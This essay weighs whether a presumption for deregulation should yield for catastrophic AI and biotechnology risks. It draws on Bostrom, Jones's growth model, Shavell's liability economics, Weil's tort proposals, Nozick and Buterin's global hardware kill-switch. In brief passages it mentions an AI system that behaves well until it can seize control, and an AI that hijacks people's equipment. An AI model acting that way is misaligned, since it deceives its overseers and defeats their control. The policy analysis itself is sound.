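In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom thinks people have avoided drawing a black one through luck rather than careful policy.

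Bostrom's main example is a history in which any science student could have made a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need plutonium or enriched uranium, which is so difficult to produce that only nine countries have the weapon. If bombs had been easy to make, governments could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have discovered it. In Bostrom's optimistic version, after a few cities had been destroyed, the police would have confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes and executed people on the spot. Before physicists did the research, nobody knew whether nuclear weapons would be easy or hard to make.

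The danger depends on how easy an attack is and how much damage it does. If five moderately skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort could produce a germ that killed billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because some group somewhere would be willing to do it. This is why engineered pathogens appear on nearly everyone's list of exceptions.

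A technology can also be dangerous because powerful people have reasons to use it. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists calculated whether the explosion would set fire to the atmosphere, and correctly concluded that it would not. The designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb later miscalculated its yield because they overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the 1945 calculation had shown a 1 per cent chance of destroying all life, and scientists had needed ten more years to settle the matter. They would have wished that everyone could wait, but they would have feared that Hitler would not, and might have gone ahead. Competition can thus lead people to risk destroying everything when none of them would have done so alone.

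Bostrom's threshold for a black ball is a disaster that kills 15 per cent of the world's population, or cuts global output by more than half for over a decade. Humanity could recover from one such disaster, so Alexander's argument about a 100 per cent stake doesn't apply directly. It would apply if the means of attack stayed easy to get, because the disasters could then continue until little was left.

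Bostrom's remedy is hard for a libertarian to accept. He says that to guard against every "easy nukes" technology, a civilisation would need to watch everyone in the world in real time. Readers dispute how far he recommends this. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* points out that Bostrom treats the case for surveillance as only about as strong as the probability that a black ball exists. Bostrom calls it an open question whether one does, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that there is none.

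He also suggests much narrower measures, such as background checks for staff in some biology laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting everyone own a machine that does it. Someone who fears the state has a reason to prefer adopting these measures early, because they are far less intrusive than anything a government would do after the first city had been lost.

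### How small a risk is small enough to ignore

Every technology has some chance of disaster, so an argument from ruin needs a threshold. In *Paralyzing Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects a general precautionary principle for the standard reason that precautions carry their own risks.

But Sunstein makes an exception for catastrophes. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) supports precautions against the worst case for three reasons. First, people sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a truly catastrophic event. Second, politicians put off precautions whose costs come at once and whose benefits come much later. Third, sometimes nobody can assign a probability to the disaster. The second reason is the reverse of the usual complaint that FDA officials are too cautious. Officials may neglect a distant catastrophe because they will probably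 have retired before anyone can blame them for it.

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, considers the maximin rule for cases where nobody knows the probabilities. The rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in which option A brings either $100 or a bullet and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people would choose B if they had no idea of the odds. But if the chance of the bullet were one in ten million, A might be better.

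The philosopher John Rawls gave three conditions that make maximin reasonable: the chooser can't estimate the probabilities, the worst outcome is intolerable, and he cares very little about gaining more than the safe minimum. AI may well meet the first two, but it fails the third for anyone who expects it to cure cancer. Sunstein warns that removing a worst case can also remove "miracles". The publication of the 1918 influenza genome, which Kurzweil and Joy opposed, comes closer to meeting all three conditions, because sharing it privately would have kept much of the benefit.

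Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, which excludes merely imagined dangers. This threshold is still vague, but it becomes clearer if one asks how much risk would justify a particular control. Suppose a testing rule for the largest AI models costs $1 billion a year, and the disaster it guards against would kill 100 million people. At $10 million a life, a typical American valuation, the loss would be $1,000 trillion. The rule is worth having if it lowers the yearly chance of the disaster by at least one in a million. A ban that costs $1 trillion a year would have to lower it by at least one in a thousand.

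There is therefore no single level of danger at which the presumption against regulation stops applying. This method's weakness is that nobody can measure a one-in-a-million chance for a new technology, and a determined regulator could claim one for almost any machine.

For a harm that is merely irreversible, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) recommends instead that regulators who don't yet know how likely or how large it is pay to keep the option of preventing it later. Hammond defends disclosure and testing of AI models on similar grounds.

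### Whether "this time is different" is a fallacy

Holly Elmore, an advocate of pausing AI development, has often been told that critics of every new technology had some reason why theirs was the dangerous one, and that most of them were wrong. In *The “technology” bucket error*, Elmore (2023) answers that the word "technology" covers ploughs, hair clips, glucose monitors and computer viruses, whose effects have almost nothing in common, so we can learn little about AI from the average record of technology. A "bucket error" is the mistake of treating separate ideas as one, as when a child thinks she can't be a writer because she misspelled a word.

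She says AI might be called a weapon or an "alien mind" as accurately as a technology, and that either label would lead to a different forecast. People who celebrate technology's record tend to leave out weapons. Countries have restricted nuclear and chemical weapons without holding back progress. She also rejects the argument that the world has never ended before, because if it had, nobody would be here to discuss it.

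In the comments on Elmore's post, Matthew Barnett agrees that nobody can tell how AI will turn out just from the fact that it is a technology. But he defends "technological progress is good" as a rule of thumb. He compares it with "lying is bad", a rule that has exceptions but reminds people tempted to lie that they need strong evidence that their case is one. Barnett also thinks people have a bias against new technologies that probably makes them overestimate the danger of AI. He sees no good argument that companies facing ordinary business incentives would cause a catastrophe by default.

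Suppose, for illustration, that one technology in a thousand would be disastrous, and that serious experts sound the alarm about all of the disastrous ones and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. A new technology that they sound the alarm about then has only about a 2 per cent chance of being disastrous. Barnett is right that the alarm alone shouldn't convince anyone that disaster is likely. But 2 per cent is twenty times the original figure, and it may be enough to justify a control when the disaster would kill everyone.

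Julian Hazell makes nearly this point in the same discussion. He says someone could put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent, expect a wonderful outcome in the other 90 per cent, and still find the risk unacceptable because it would be so hard to reverse course. Barnett answers that the existential risk from AI is far too high, that he supports "careful regulation", and that he objects only to calling AI an exception to the rule that technology is good.

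So Barnett and Elmore disagree more about a forecast than about policy. Alexander's argument holds even if AI is unlikely to turn out badly, as long as there is a realistic chance of total loss. Someone can therefore presume that a technology will probably do more good than harm without presuming that developers should be free to build it.

### How much extinction risk faster growth could justify

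If some chance of extinction is tolerable, the next question is how much. Charles Jones, a Stanford University economist who studies growth, gives a simple economic model for this in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023).

In the model, a society decides to use advanced AI for T years. During that time consumption per person grows at the rate g, from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and in each year there is a chance δ that AI kills everyone, so the probability of survival is e^(−δT). The society chooses T to make

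e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

as large as possible, where u(c) measures how good life is at consumption c and extinction counts as zero.

An extra year of AI is worth the risk as long as δ × v(c) is less than g, where δ is the yearly risk, g is the growth rate with AI, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans typically value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so v is now about 6. As growth makes people richer, v rises and the same risk does more harm. Society should stop using AI when v reaches g/δ. Jones supposes that AI raises growth from the usual 2 per cent a year to 10 per cent and that the yearly risk is 1 per cent, though he calls the risk figures "completely made up". With these numbers, society stops when v reaches 10.

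How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number, γ. When γ is 1, u is the logarithm of consumption plus a constant, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to the quality of life. When γ is 2 or more, the quality of life can't rise above a fixed ceiling, however rich people become.

| Preferences | Years of AI use | Consumption multiplied by | Total extinction risk accepted |
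|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic (γ = 1) | 40 | 55 | 33 per cent |
| More cautious (γ = 2) | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4 per cent |
| Still more cautious (γ = 3) | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2 per cent |

If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, g/δ falls to 5, which is below 6, so the society should not use AI at all under any of the three. Doubling the yearly risk, which nobody knows, therefore reduces the time the society should use AI from forty years to none.

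A gambler who values money by its logarithm refuses any chance of losing everything, because the logarithm makes ruin infinitely bad. Jones's society also uses a logarithm, but it accepts a one in three chance of extinction because Jones gives extinction a finite value, six units below an American's life today. The decision therefore depends less on the shape of the curve than on how bad one thinks extinction is.

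In a second model, Jones treats the risk as a single gamble taken when AI arrives, and calculates the highest risk worth running.

| Preferences | 10 per cent growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10 per cent growth and lifespans of 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost logarithmic (γ = 1.01) | 35 per cent | 93 per cent | 57 per cent |
| γ = 2 | 4.9 per cent | 7.1 per cent | 29 per cent |
| γ = 3 | 1.9 per cent | 2.6 per cent | 26.5 per cent |

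With cautious preferences, even infinite wealth justifies very little risk. When γ is 2, life today is worth 6 and the best possible life is worth 7, so unlimited wealth makes life only a sixth better. Longer lives could justify more risk, because an extra century of life is the same sort of good as the years that extinction would take away. The case for accepting a large risk from AI therefore depends much more on longer lives through medicine than on greater wealth. Rawls's condition that AI seemed to fail also concerns how much the possible gains matter.

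Jones weights future generations with a discount rate, and lowering it to give them more weight can either raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI only makes people richer, a lower rate moves the acceptable risk towards zero. If AI also doubles lifespans, a lower rate can raise the acceptable risk above 90 per cent, because so many future people would enjoy the longer lives. A result that extreme is a reason to distrust the model over very long periods. Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people. Many would disagree, and he notes that counting extinction as worse could lower his figures.

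More importantly, the model compares using AI with never using it, while most of the controls in dispute would only delay it. Jones mentions that delay might be best, and his second model can be used to estimate how much value would be lost by waiting. With γ = 2, 10 per cent growth and doubled lifespans, a one-year wait loses about 0.6 per cent of the value of having AI immediately. If the risk today is 10 per cent, waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk to about 9.5 per cent or less, and waiting ten years is worthwhile if it lowers the risk to about 5 per cent or less. So a society that might be right to accept a 10 per cent risk if the alternative were no AI ever could still be wrong to accept it if a year of testing would lower the risk to 9 per cent.

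### Whether slower growth is safer

All this assumes that a world without AI is in no danger of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) reject that assumption in *Existential Risk and Growth*. If dangerous technology such as nuclear weapons already exists, a society that stops developing remains exposed to it indefinitely. At a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of catastrophe passes 50 per cent after about 700 years and keeps rising.

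Faster growth can lower the total risk in two ways. It shortens the time a society spends at each dangerous stage of technology. It also makes people richer, so they value extra consumption less, have more to lose, and become willing to give up more for safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) restates the model with a yearly risk proportional to C^ε × x^β, where C is consumption and x is the share of output that people consume rather than give up for safety. The risk rises at first as C grows, then falls once people reduce x fast enough. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and Aschenbrenner's original paper calls the dangerous stretch in the middle a "time of perils".

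For example, suppose a society faces a 0.2 per cent risk of ruin each year for the century it needs to become rich enough to make itself safe. The total risk is about 18 per cent. If it grows twice as fast, it needs only fifty years, and the total risk is about 10 per cent. This is also an answer to Taleb's claim that repeated risks end in certain ruin, which holds only if the risk doesn't shrink quickly enough over time.

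The argument fails if speed itself adds enough danger. In the example, if growing twice as fast also doubled the yearly risk, the total would be 18 per cent again. The 2024 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* accepts that the benefit would be cancelled if policy failures were extreme enough, or if speed directly added enough to the total risk. Aschenbrenner's original paper also allows that under some conditions no policy can prevent an eventual catastrophe.

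AI may be such a case. If the main danger comes from switching on the first superhuman system, it comes all at once, so hurrying doesn't reduce it by shortening the years of exposure. *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* quotes a comment that the argument probably fails when the peak of risk is high enough. If the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, a twenty-year pause would add about 2 per cent to the total, so it would clearly be worth it if it cut the risk from AI from 30 per cent to 20 per cent. If AI added only 1 per cent, the pause would increase the total risk.

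Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result also depends on a planner who sees the danger and sacrifices consumption to reduce it. *The Economics of p(doom)* warns that people may not do this if an AI system's values become fixed before anyone realises that growth has made the world more dangerous. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses this kind of model to support giving safety more weight than faster growth, since earlier work by Aschenbrenner and by Jones describes societies that turn towards safety as they grow richer. A supporter of deregulation can use the models to argue against stopping technology in general, but not against spending or rules that make a particular technology safer, because without such efforts the risk in Aschenbrenner's model never falls.

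## The argument from harms that no company could pay for

Even someone who agrees that a technology needs to be made safer can ask why officials should write the rules. A government could rely on liability instead, since a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to be careful. Many believers in markets therefore prefer liability to rules set in advance. Economists have worked out fairly precisely when liability is the worse choice.

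### When liability works better than rules

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, made the standard comparison of liability and regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He argues that the choice between them should depend on four factors: whether officials or private parties know more about the risk, whether those parties could pay in full for the harm, whether anyone would sue them, and what each system costs to run.

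Knowledge and running costs usually favour liability. A chemical company knows its own plant better than an inspector does. Inspectors have to visit every plant, including those that would never have had an accident, while courts deal only with accidents that happen. The other two conditions favour rules, because a company that can't pay, or that nobody will sue, bears only part of the harm it does and has too little reason to prevent it.

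For most software, all four conditions favour liability. If a shop's chatbot quotes a customer the wrong price, the customer knows whom to sue and the shop can afford to lose. Where the conditions conflict, Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) finds that society generally does better to use both liability and regulation. Regulation alone leads to the wrong level of safety because regulators lack information, and liability alone does so because some injurers escape paying.

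### A company can lose only what it has

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) studies injurers who can't pay for all the harm they cause. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that costs other people $100,000 exactly like a $30,000 one, because he loses everything either way. He therefore takes too little care and does the dangerous thing too often. For the same reason, an electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant rather than a safer plant, even though the nuclear plant could do billions of dollars of damage.

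In Shavell's model, a person takes care at a cost of x. More care lowers the probability of an accident, p(x), and an accident does harm of L. Society wants to minimise

x + p(x)L

but someone whose assets, y, are smaller than L, and who has no particular dislike of risk, minimises

x + p(x)y.

He stops adding precautions sooner, and if y is small enough he takes none.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, applies this reasoning to AI in *Before Leviathan Wakes*, an essay in Hyperdimensional. Ball calls himself a libertarian in most ways that matter for policy. He opposes pauses in AI development and nearly all AI regulation, including rules on algorithmic pricing and discrimination. He makes an exception for catastrophes that people might cause by misusing advanced models, such as attacks on hospitals, banks and power plants. He imagines that Anthropic releases a model and someone uses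 it for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. He puts Anthropic's value at $800 billion, so the company could pay for at most 16 per cent of the harm.

If the chance of this attack is 1 per cent a year, the expected harm is $50 billion a year, of which the company expects to pay $8 billion. A precaution that halved the chance would prevent $25 billion of expected harm a year but save the company only $4 billion. If the precaution costs $5 billion a year, society should want it, but the company would lose money by buying it. The threat of being sued therefore gives the company reason to buy only precautions that cost less than 16 per cent of the harm they are expected to prevent.

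The decision to release the model goes wrong in the same way. If the release earns $10 billion a year before damages, the company comes out $2 billion ahead. But the expected harm is $50 billion, so the release benefits society only if customers gain more than $40 billion a year beyond what they pay.

Liability gives a company no reason to make a disaster smaller once the damage exceeds what it owns. A safeguard that cut the damage from $5 trillion to $1 trillion would save the company nothing if it would be bankrupt in both cases. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, makes this point in Noema magazine using the example of an AI system that kills a million people. At $10 million a life, the harm is $10 trillion, and a company worth $800 billion could pay 8 per cent of it.

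Ball concludes that companies have little incentive to avoid such harms. I think that goes too far, because the possibility of losing $800 billion is still a strong incentive. Companies can also be cautious for reasons other than lawsuits, as Anthropic was when it withheld Mythos. But those reasons weaken when a rival is about to release something similar, and liability was supposed to work without relying on companies being conscientious.

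Shavell's result has a technical exception. Money that a company spends on safety is money its victims can't take later, so if the company goes bankrupt, the victims in effect bear part of the cost of care. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* discusses when this leads companies to take too much care, and argues that it can never do so when precautions only reduce the size of the harm. With a 1 per cent chance of disaster, the discount on safety is only about 1 per cent, far too little to make up for the 84 per cent of the harm that the company doesn't pay for.

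### Whether to punish carelessness or charge for all harm

The kind of liability also matters. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less than proper care.

Suppose a court would treat the $5 billion precaution as proper care. The company expects to lose $8 billion a year without the precaution but would owe nothing with it, even if the attack happened, so it now buys the precaution. Shavell proves more generally that some people with too few assets to take proper care under strict liability will take it under negligence.

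A negligence rule has two drawbacks here. The court must decide what proper care is, which for a new technology may be as hard for a judge as for a regulator. And a company that takes proper care pays nothing for the $25 billion of expected harm that remains, so it still has too much incentive to release the model.

### Defence against violence, and what it permits

Ball also makes the political argument that national defence is one of the main reasons for having a state. Very few libertarians would deny it. The philosopher Robert Nozick thought only a minimal state could be justified, and LibreTexts' *Anarchy State and Utopia (Robert Nozick)* lists protection against force first among that state's functions.

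This argument doesn't depend on whether anyone can pay. If Anthropic had $5 trillion, a libertarian would still want the state to prevent the attack, just as he wants the police to stop a murder even when the murderer is rich enough to compensate the victim's family.

But the argument is incomplete. It clearly allows the state to stop and punish the attacker, but the company that made the model has attacked nobody, and perhaps nobody will ever misuse the model. A rule about how the company tests or releases it restricts someone who has so far done nothing wrong. A libertarian who opposes regulation because it violates rights needs a further reason to accept that.

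### Nozick on acts that only might do harm

In the fourth chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick asks why a society shouldn't permit any violation of a person's rights as long as the violator pays full compensation afterwards. One of his answers is fear. A man who hears that someone slipped, broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think that person lucky. But if a stranger tells him "I may break your arm next month, and I'll pay you $2,000 if I do", he will spend the month afraid. Everyone else who may be attacked is afraid too, and nobody compensates them for that fear. Nozick adds that some injuries can't be compensated, and that the attacker may not have the money.

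Nozick then asks how small a chance of harm must be before imposing it on someone stops violating that person's rights. A limit on expected harm would have to be very low, because the natural-rights tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates someone's rights. If a life is valued at $10 million, a one in a billion chance of death has an expected cost of a penny, so a limit set there would forbid much of ordinary life. He finds it difficult to imagine a principled place for the tradition to draw the line.

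He considers three ways to treat a risky act:

1. Forbid it, and punish anyone who does it even if no harm follows.
2. Permit it if the person who does it compensates those he actually harms.
3. Permit it if he compensates everyone he puts at risk, whether or not he harms them.

Under ordinary liability, a company pays only the people it harms. Paying everyone at risk seems fairer to Nozick, particularly when the risk is death, since nobody can compensate the dead. In the example above, if the whole world shared the risk, the company would owe each of 8 billion people about $6 a year. Nozick expects calculating and making such payments to be enormously expensive.

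Nozick is torn over whether to let people put others at risk when they have neither the money nor the insurance to pay for the harm they might do. Nearly everything people do puts others at some risk, so a society that forbade all such acts would hardly be free. But he asks why some people should "have to bear the costs of others' freedom."

His answer, which he calls the Principle of Compensation, is that people may forbid certain risky acts but must compensate those whom the prohibition disadvantages. An epileptic might drive all his life without hurting anyone. If others forbid him to drive for their own safety, they owe him compensation, such as the cost of taxis, because almost everyone drives and the ban leaves him worse off than people normally are. They owe nothing to a man they stop from playing Russian roulette on them. They also owe nothing to a manufacturer they stop from using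 an efficient process that might injure the neighbours, because he still has other, less profitable options.

A company forbidden to release its most capable model resembles the manufacturer, because it can still sell its other models. Someone forbidden to use any AI system, when everyone around him used one at work, would be more like the epileptic. So on Nozick's view, a government that restricts a few developers probably owes them nothing, while one that restricts ordinary users may owe them a substitute.

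A follower of Nozick can't easily reject this principle, because Nozick's case for the state depends on it. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains that he had to show anarchists why the strongest protection agency in an area may stop other people from enforcing their own rights. His reason is that private enforcement puts everyone nearby at great risk, and he requires compensation for those who have to give it up. If forbidding a merely risky act were always wrong, that argument would fail and the minimal state would have no justification.

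Still, Nozick doesn't say how large a risk must be to justify a prohibition. The closest he comes is to observe that people won't pay the compensation a prohibition requires, and so won't impose it, if the extra safety is worth less than the disadvantage to those restricted. Applying that test to a pathogen or an AI model requires estimates of costs and probabilities, which a theory of rights doesn't supply.

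### Posner's route through cost-benefit analysis

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, tried to supply such estimates in *Catastrophe* (2004). *The Big One* (Parson, 2007) reviews its argument closely. Posner examined asteroids, climate change, bioterrorism and the remote risk that a particle accelerator would destroy the Earth. He set aside superintelligent machines because he thought they were decades away.

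Posner's method adapts a rule from negligence law. Judge Learned Hand held that an injurer is at fault if he skips a precaution that costs less than the expected loss from the accident. Posner divides what a government spends each year on avoiding a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause, which gives the probability at which that spending would be about right. If the real probability is much higher, the government should do more.

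Posner imagined a bioterrorist attack that killed 100 million Americans. At $7 million a life, the loss is $700 trillion, which he raised to $1,000 trillion to include other damage. The United States was spending about $2 billion a year on prevention, which would be the right amount if the chance of such an attack were two in a million a year. Parson's own guess is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. Posner concluded that the government was doing too little, without treating any harm as infinite. He applied the reasoning courts use for ordinary accidents to a harm too large for any court to remedy.

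Parson finds the method crude. It ignores the reduction in risk that further spending would bring, and if nothing can lower the risk, the right amount to spend is zero. The answer can depend on a probability that nobody knows. Posner put the accelerator's benefits at $250 million a year and the chance of disaster at one in 10 million a year, and on those figures society loses $100 million by running it. Physicists at the European laboratory CERN had put the upper limit at one in 500 million. With that figure, the expected loss from the disaster falls from $500 million to $10 million, and the accelerator is worth running.

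The method also can't be used to choose between controls. The main ones proposed against bioterrorism were greater police powers and limits on who may do certain research and publish it. Posner relied on his judgment that civil libertarians were exaggerating, rather than trying to put a price on lost liberty. Mises Daily, a libertarian publication, called his solutions statist and the state the greatest catastrophe of all. Parson is more sympathetic and thinks some restrictions may be warranted, but he is "deeply skeptical" about whom to trust to choose them. Like Bostrom, he expects a successful attack to lead to much harsher restrictions.

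### Compulsory insurance

If the problem is that companies can't pay for the harm they cause, the law could require them to buy insurance. Few would buy enough voluntarily, because much of the premium would cover losses they would never have had to pay. In Shavell's example, a man with $30,000 insures himself for $100,000, and 70 per cent of his premium covers such losses. For the company in Ball's example, the share would be 84 per cent.

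If insurance were compulsory, the company would pay a premium of about $50 billion a year, equal to the full expected harm, and would release the model only if it was worth at least that much. An insurer that could verify the $5 billion precaution would cut the premium by $25 billion, so the company would take the precaution. In principle, this solves both of Shavell's problems without a regulator.

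In practice, the effect of compulsory insurance depends on what insurers can see. Shavell describes an electricity company worth $200 million that the law requires to carry $1 billion of insurance. If its insurer can't tell how well it trains its operators, the company may spend less on training than it would if its own $200 million were at stake. Compulsory insurance can therefore make people less careful. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2004) reaches the same conclusion. An insurer of AI companies would need to know what each model can do and how well the company guards it, which is much of what a government tester would want to know. Unlike the tester, the insurer would lose its own money if it were too lax and lose customers if it were too strict.

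Insurance also limits how far the exception should extend. Shavell points out that a nightclub fire or a batch of spoiled food can do more harm than the business responsible is worth. If every such harm justified control in advance, the presumption in favour of deregulation would cover very little. But an insurer can afford to pay for a nightclub fire and can check the fire exits. Someone who favours deregulation can therefore accept Shavell's argument and still prefer mandatory insurance to licences for nightclubs. The case for control in advance is much stronger where the harm would bankrupt the insurers too.

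No private insurer could pay $5 trillion. A government could promise to cover the rest, or cap what companies owe, as some have done for nuclear power. But taxpayers or victims would then bear the loss, and the company would have no more incentive to prevent it than before.

Shavell considers several other remedies. The law could admit only companies with large assets. But that would exclude some companies that could pay for the expected harm but not for the worst case, and in AI it would protect the biggest companies from competition. The law could also make a parent company pay. A parent worth another $2 trillion would raise the share of the $5 trillion at stake that could be paid from 16 to 56 per cent. Or the law could threaten executives with prison, which may deter people who would not be deterred by losing their money, though imprisonment is costly.

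### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* starts from the fact that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters so large that nobody could pay compensation. He proposes making companies pay for that risk before a disaster happens. When a company causes a smaller harm through conduct that also risked catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for that risk.

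Suppose a careless practice has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $100 trillion of harm, an expected loss of $10 billion. The same practice has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a small accident. If a court would award $100 billion in punitive damages after a small accident, the company's expected payment is $10 billion, equal to the expected loss from the catastrophe. A company worth $800 billion could pay the award. But if the chance of a small accident were only 1 in 100, the award would have to be $1 trillion, and the company again could not pay.

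Weil concedes that his scheme deters only disasters associated with smaller, likelier incidents. It may do little about an AI system that behaves well until it can take control, though he isn't sure any politically feasible policy would do much about that risk either. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he also accepts that companies might learn to prevent the small accidents while barely reducing the catastrophic risk, which would remove the warnings those accidents provide. He would therefore base the award on how closely the two risks are correlated, so that a company pays most for the accidents that best predict a catastrophe.

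Weil's proposal would require large changes in American law, which generally requires victims to prove negligence and limits punitive damages. He would extend to frontier AI the strict liability that already applies to abnormally dangerous activities. *Your AI Breaks It?* gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples of such activities. By February 2026, according to Harvard College (2026), his plan also included insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities.

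Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, rejects the view of three other scholars that lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. But the damages he proposes lack one of the main advantages of liability, which is that courts normally measure harm that has already happened and don't have to forecast. To set these damages, a judge or jury would have to estimate the probability and size of a catastrophe that has never occurred, which is the same guess that believers in markets don't trust regulators to make.

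### Harms with no proof of cause or no survivors

A company may also escape paying because nobody can prove what it did. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan separate this problem from insolvency, which economists had often treated as the same thing. A company worth $800 billion that causes $400 billion of harm can pay for all of it. But if victims have a one in two chance of tracing the harm to the company, it expects to pay $200 billion. A court could correct this by doubling the damages to $800 billion. If the chance were one in four, the court would have to award $1.6 trillion, and the company could pay only half of that.

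Engineered pathogens are especially hard to trace. Someone who catches a new virus on another continent may never learn whether it came from nature, a laboratory accident or an attack, let alone which company sold the DNA or which AI model its makers used for advice. Insurance doesn't help, because insurers pay only claims that someone can prove.

| Harm | Ordinary liability | Compulsory insurance | Punitive damages for near misses |
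|---|---|---|---|
| A $50 million loss to one hospital | Enough if the company can pay | Enough for a small company that can't | Unnecessary |
| A $5 trillion cyberattack | The company pays at most 16 per cent | Beyond any private insurer | Useful if smaller attacks come first and victims can trace them |
| A pandemic from an engineered virus | Victims may never learn the source | Insurers face no provable claim | Useful only after a smaller accident with a known cause |
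| Human extinction | No plaintiff survives | Nobody survives to claim | Useful only if a warning comes first |

The market's remedies can therefore replace advance regulation for most harms that AI or biotechnology might cause, including some very large ones. But for untraceable pandemics and extinction, they work only if a smaller accident happens first and somebody can prove who caused it.

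## Building defences instead of restricting the technology

Liability and insurance leave the worst harms uncovered, but a government that doesn't want to restrict a technology can also try to reduce its harms. If most buildings cleaned their air well enough to stop a new virus spreading, it would matter much less who knew how to make one. This approach appeals to people who favour deregulation by default, because it uses more technology to protect against a dangerous one.

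### Buterin's defensive acceleration

The best-known argument for building defences comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. *My techno-optimism* (Buterin 2023) is a reply to a manifesto in which Marc Andreessen called for faster technological progress. Buterin agrees with much of the manifesto. He thinks that delaying technology by even a decade does enormous harm, and that the FDA is far too slow. But he doesn't think the pursuit of profit will automatically produce the right technologies.

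Vitalik Buterin sorts technologies by whether they make it easier to attack people or to protect them. Nuclear weapons favour attack, vaccines favour defence, and nuclear power favours neither. He wants people to develop the defensive ones faster, a policy he calls d/acc. The "d" stands mainly for "defensive", but also for "decentralised", "democratic" and "differential".

Buterin's argument should interest libertarians because good defences leave governments with fewer reasons to coerce people. If researchers can make a vaccine quickly, officials have less reason to pursue people who spread the disease. If computers are secure, the police have less reason to invade everyone's privacy to catch hackers. He gives the example of Switzerland, whose mountains make it hard to invade and have helped it keep a weak central government.

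In biology, he wants better air filtering, cheap tests, sewage monitoring for pathogens, and research on far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that kills germs in the air. He hopes people worldwide could eventually have a vaccine within a month of an outbreak. In computer security, he points to the protected chips inside phones, which can stay safe even if a hacker controls the rest of the phone. For disputes about what is true, he likes Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that attaches a correction to a post when users across the political spectrum approve the correction.

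Buterin supports his optimism with the examples of smog and the ozone layer, where people deliberately repaired damage from earlier technology. But they did so after years of harm, and nobody could repair anything after extinction. He accepts that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, and says his list of defences doesn't solve that problem. His long-term answer is to connect human minds to computers through brain implants, so that people can keep up with AI.

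### A switch for the world's AI hardware

Critics worried about AI safety objected that superintelligence might be only about six years away, too soon for most of these defences. Buterin called this the most compelling argument against his essay, so in *d/acc* (2025) he described two controls he could support.

One is liability. He would put it on the users of AI where possible, since they decide what to do with it, and also on the companies that build AI or offer it as a service. More unusually, he suggests that if an AI hijacks someone's equipment, the owner should be liable for the harm it does with it. A hospital with careless security might have to pay for an attack launched from its computers. This would give owners a reason to improve their security, but few hospitals could pay for a catastrophe, so Shavell's problem applies here too.

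The other control is a temporary worldwide slowdown of computing, which Buterin would support only if he became convinced that liability was too weak. It would work like this:

1. Manufacturers build a security chip into industrial AI hardware, but not into consumer computers.
2. Every week the hardware must receive digital signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. Without all three signatures, it stops.
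3. The same signatures unlock every machine, so the three bodies can't keep one company or one army running while they stop everyone else.

He would use this switch if an AI system close to superintelligence began doing things that risked catastrophic damage. It is meant to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years, to give people time to prepare. He thinks a year of work in an emergency can easily be worth a hundred years of complacency.

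The design avoids two faults that Buterin sees in ordinary AI rules. Governments tend to exempt their own armed forces, which this scheme makes difficult. Rules also tend to be written for current technology, so they can become outdated. SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, but a few months after Newsom vetoed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek had a leading model with a reported training cost of $6 million. Computing power has mattered through several generations of AI, so a limit on hardware should last longer.

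But because the hardware needs all three signatures, any one of the bodies could stop most of the world's AI by mistake, or threaten to do so to get something it wanted. The shutdown would also do more harm each year, as more hospitals and businesses came to rely on AI. And hardware that companies had already bought would have no lock, so governments would need to require the chips years before the warning signs appeared, even if nobody ever used the lock.

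Buterin calls both controls "temporary stopgaps" because he thinks a laptop in five years will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do today. He wants defences to be ready by then.

### A crash programme for AI safety

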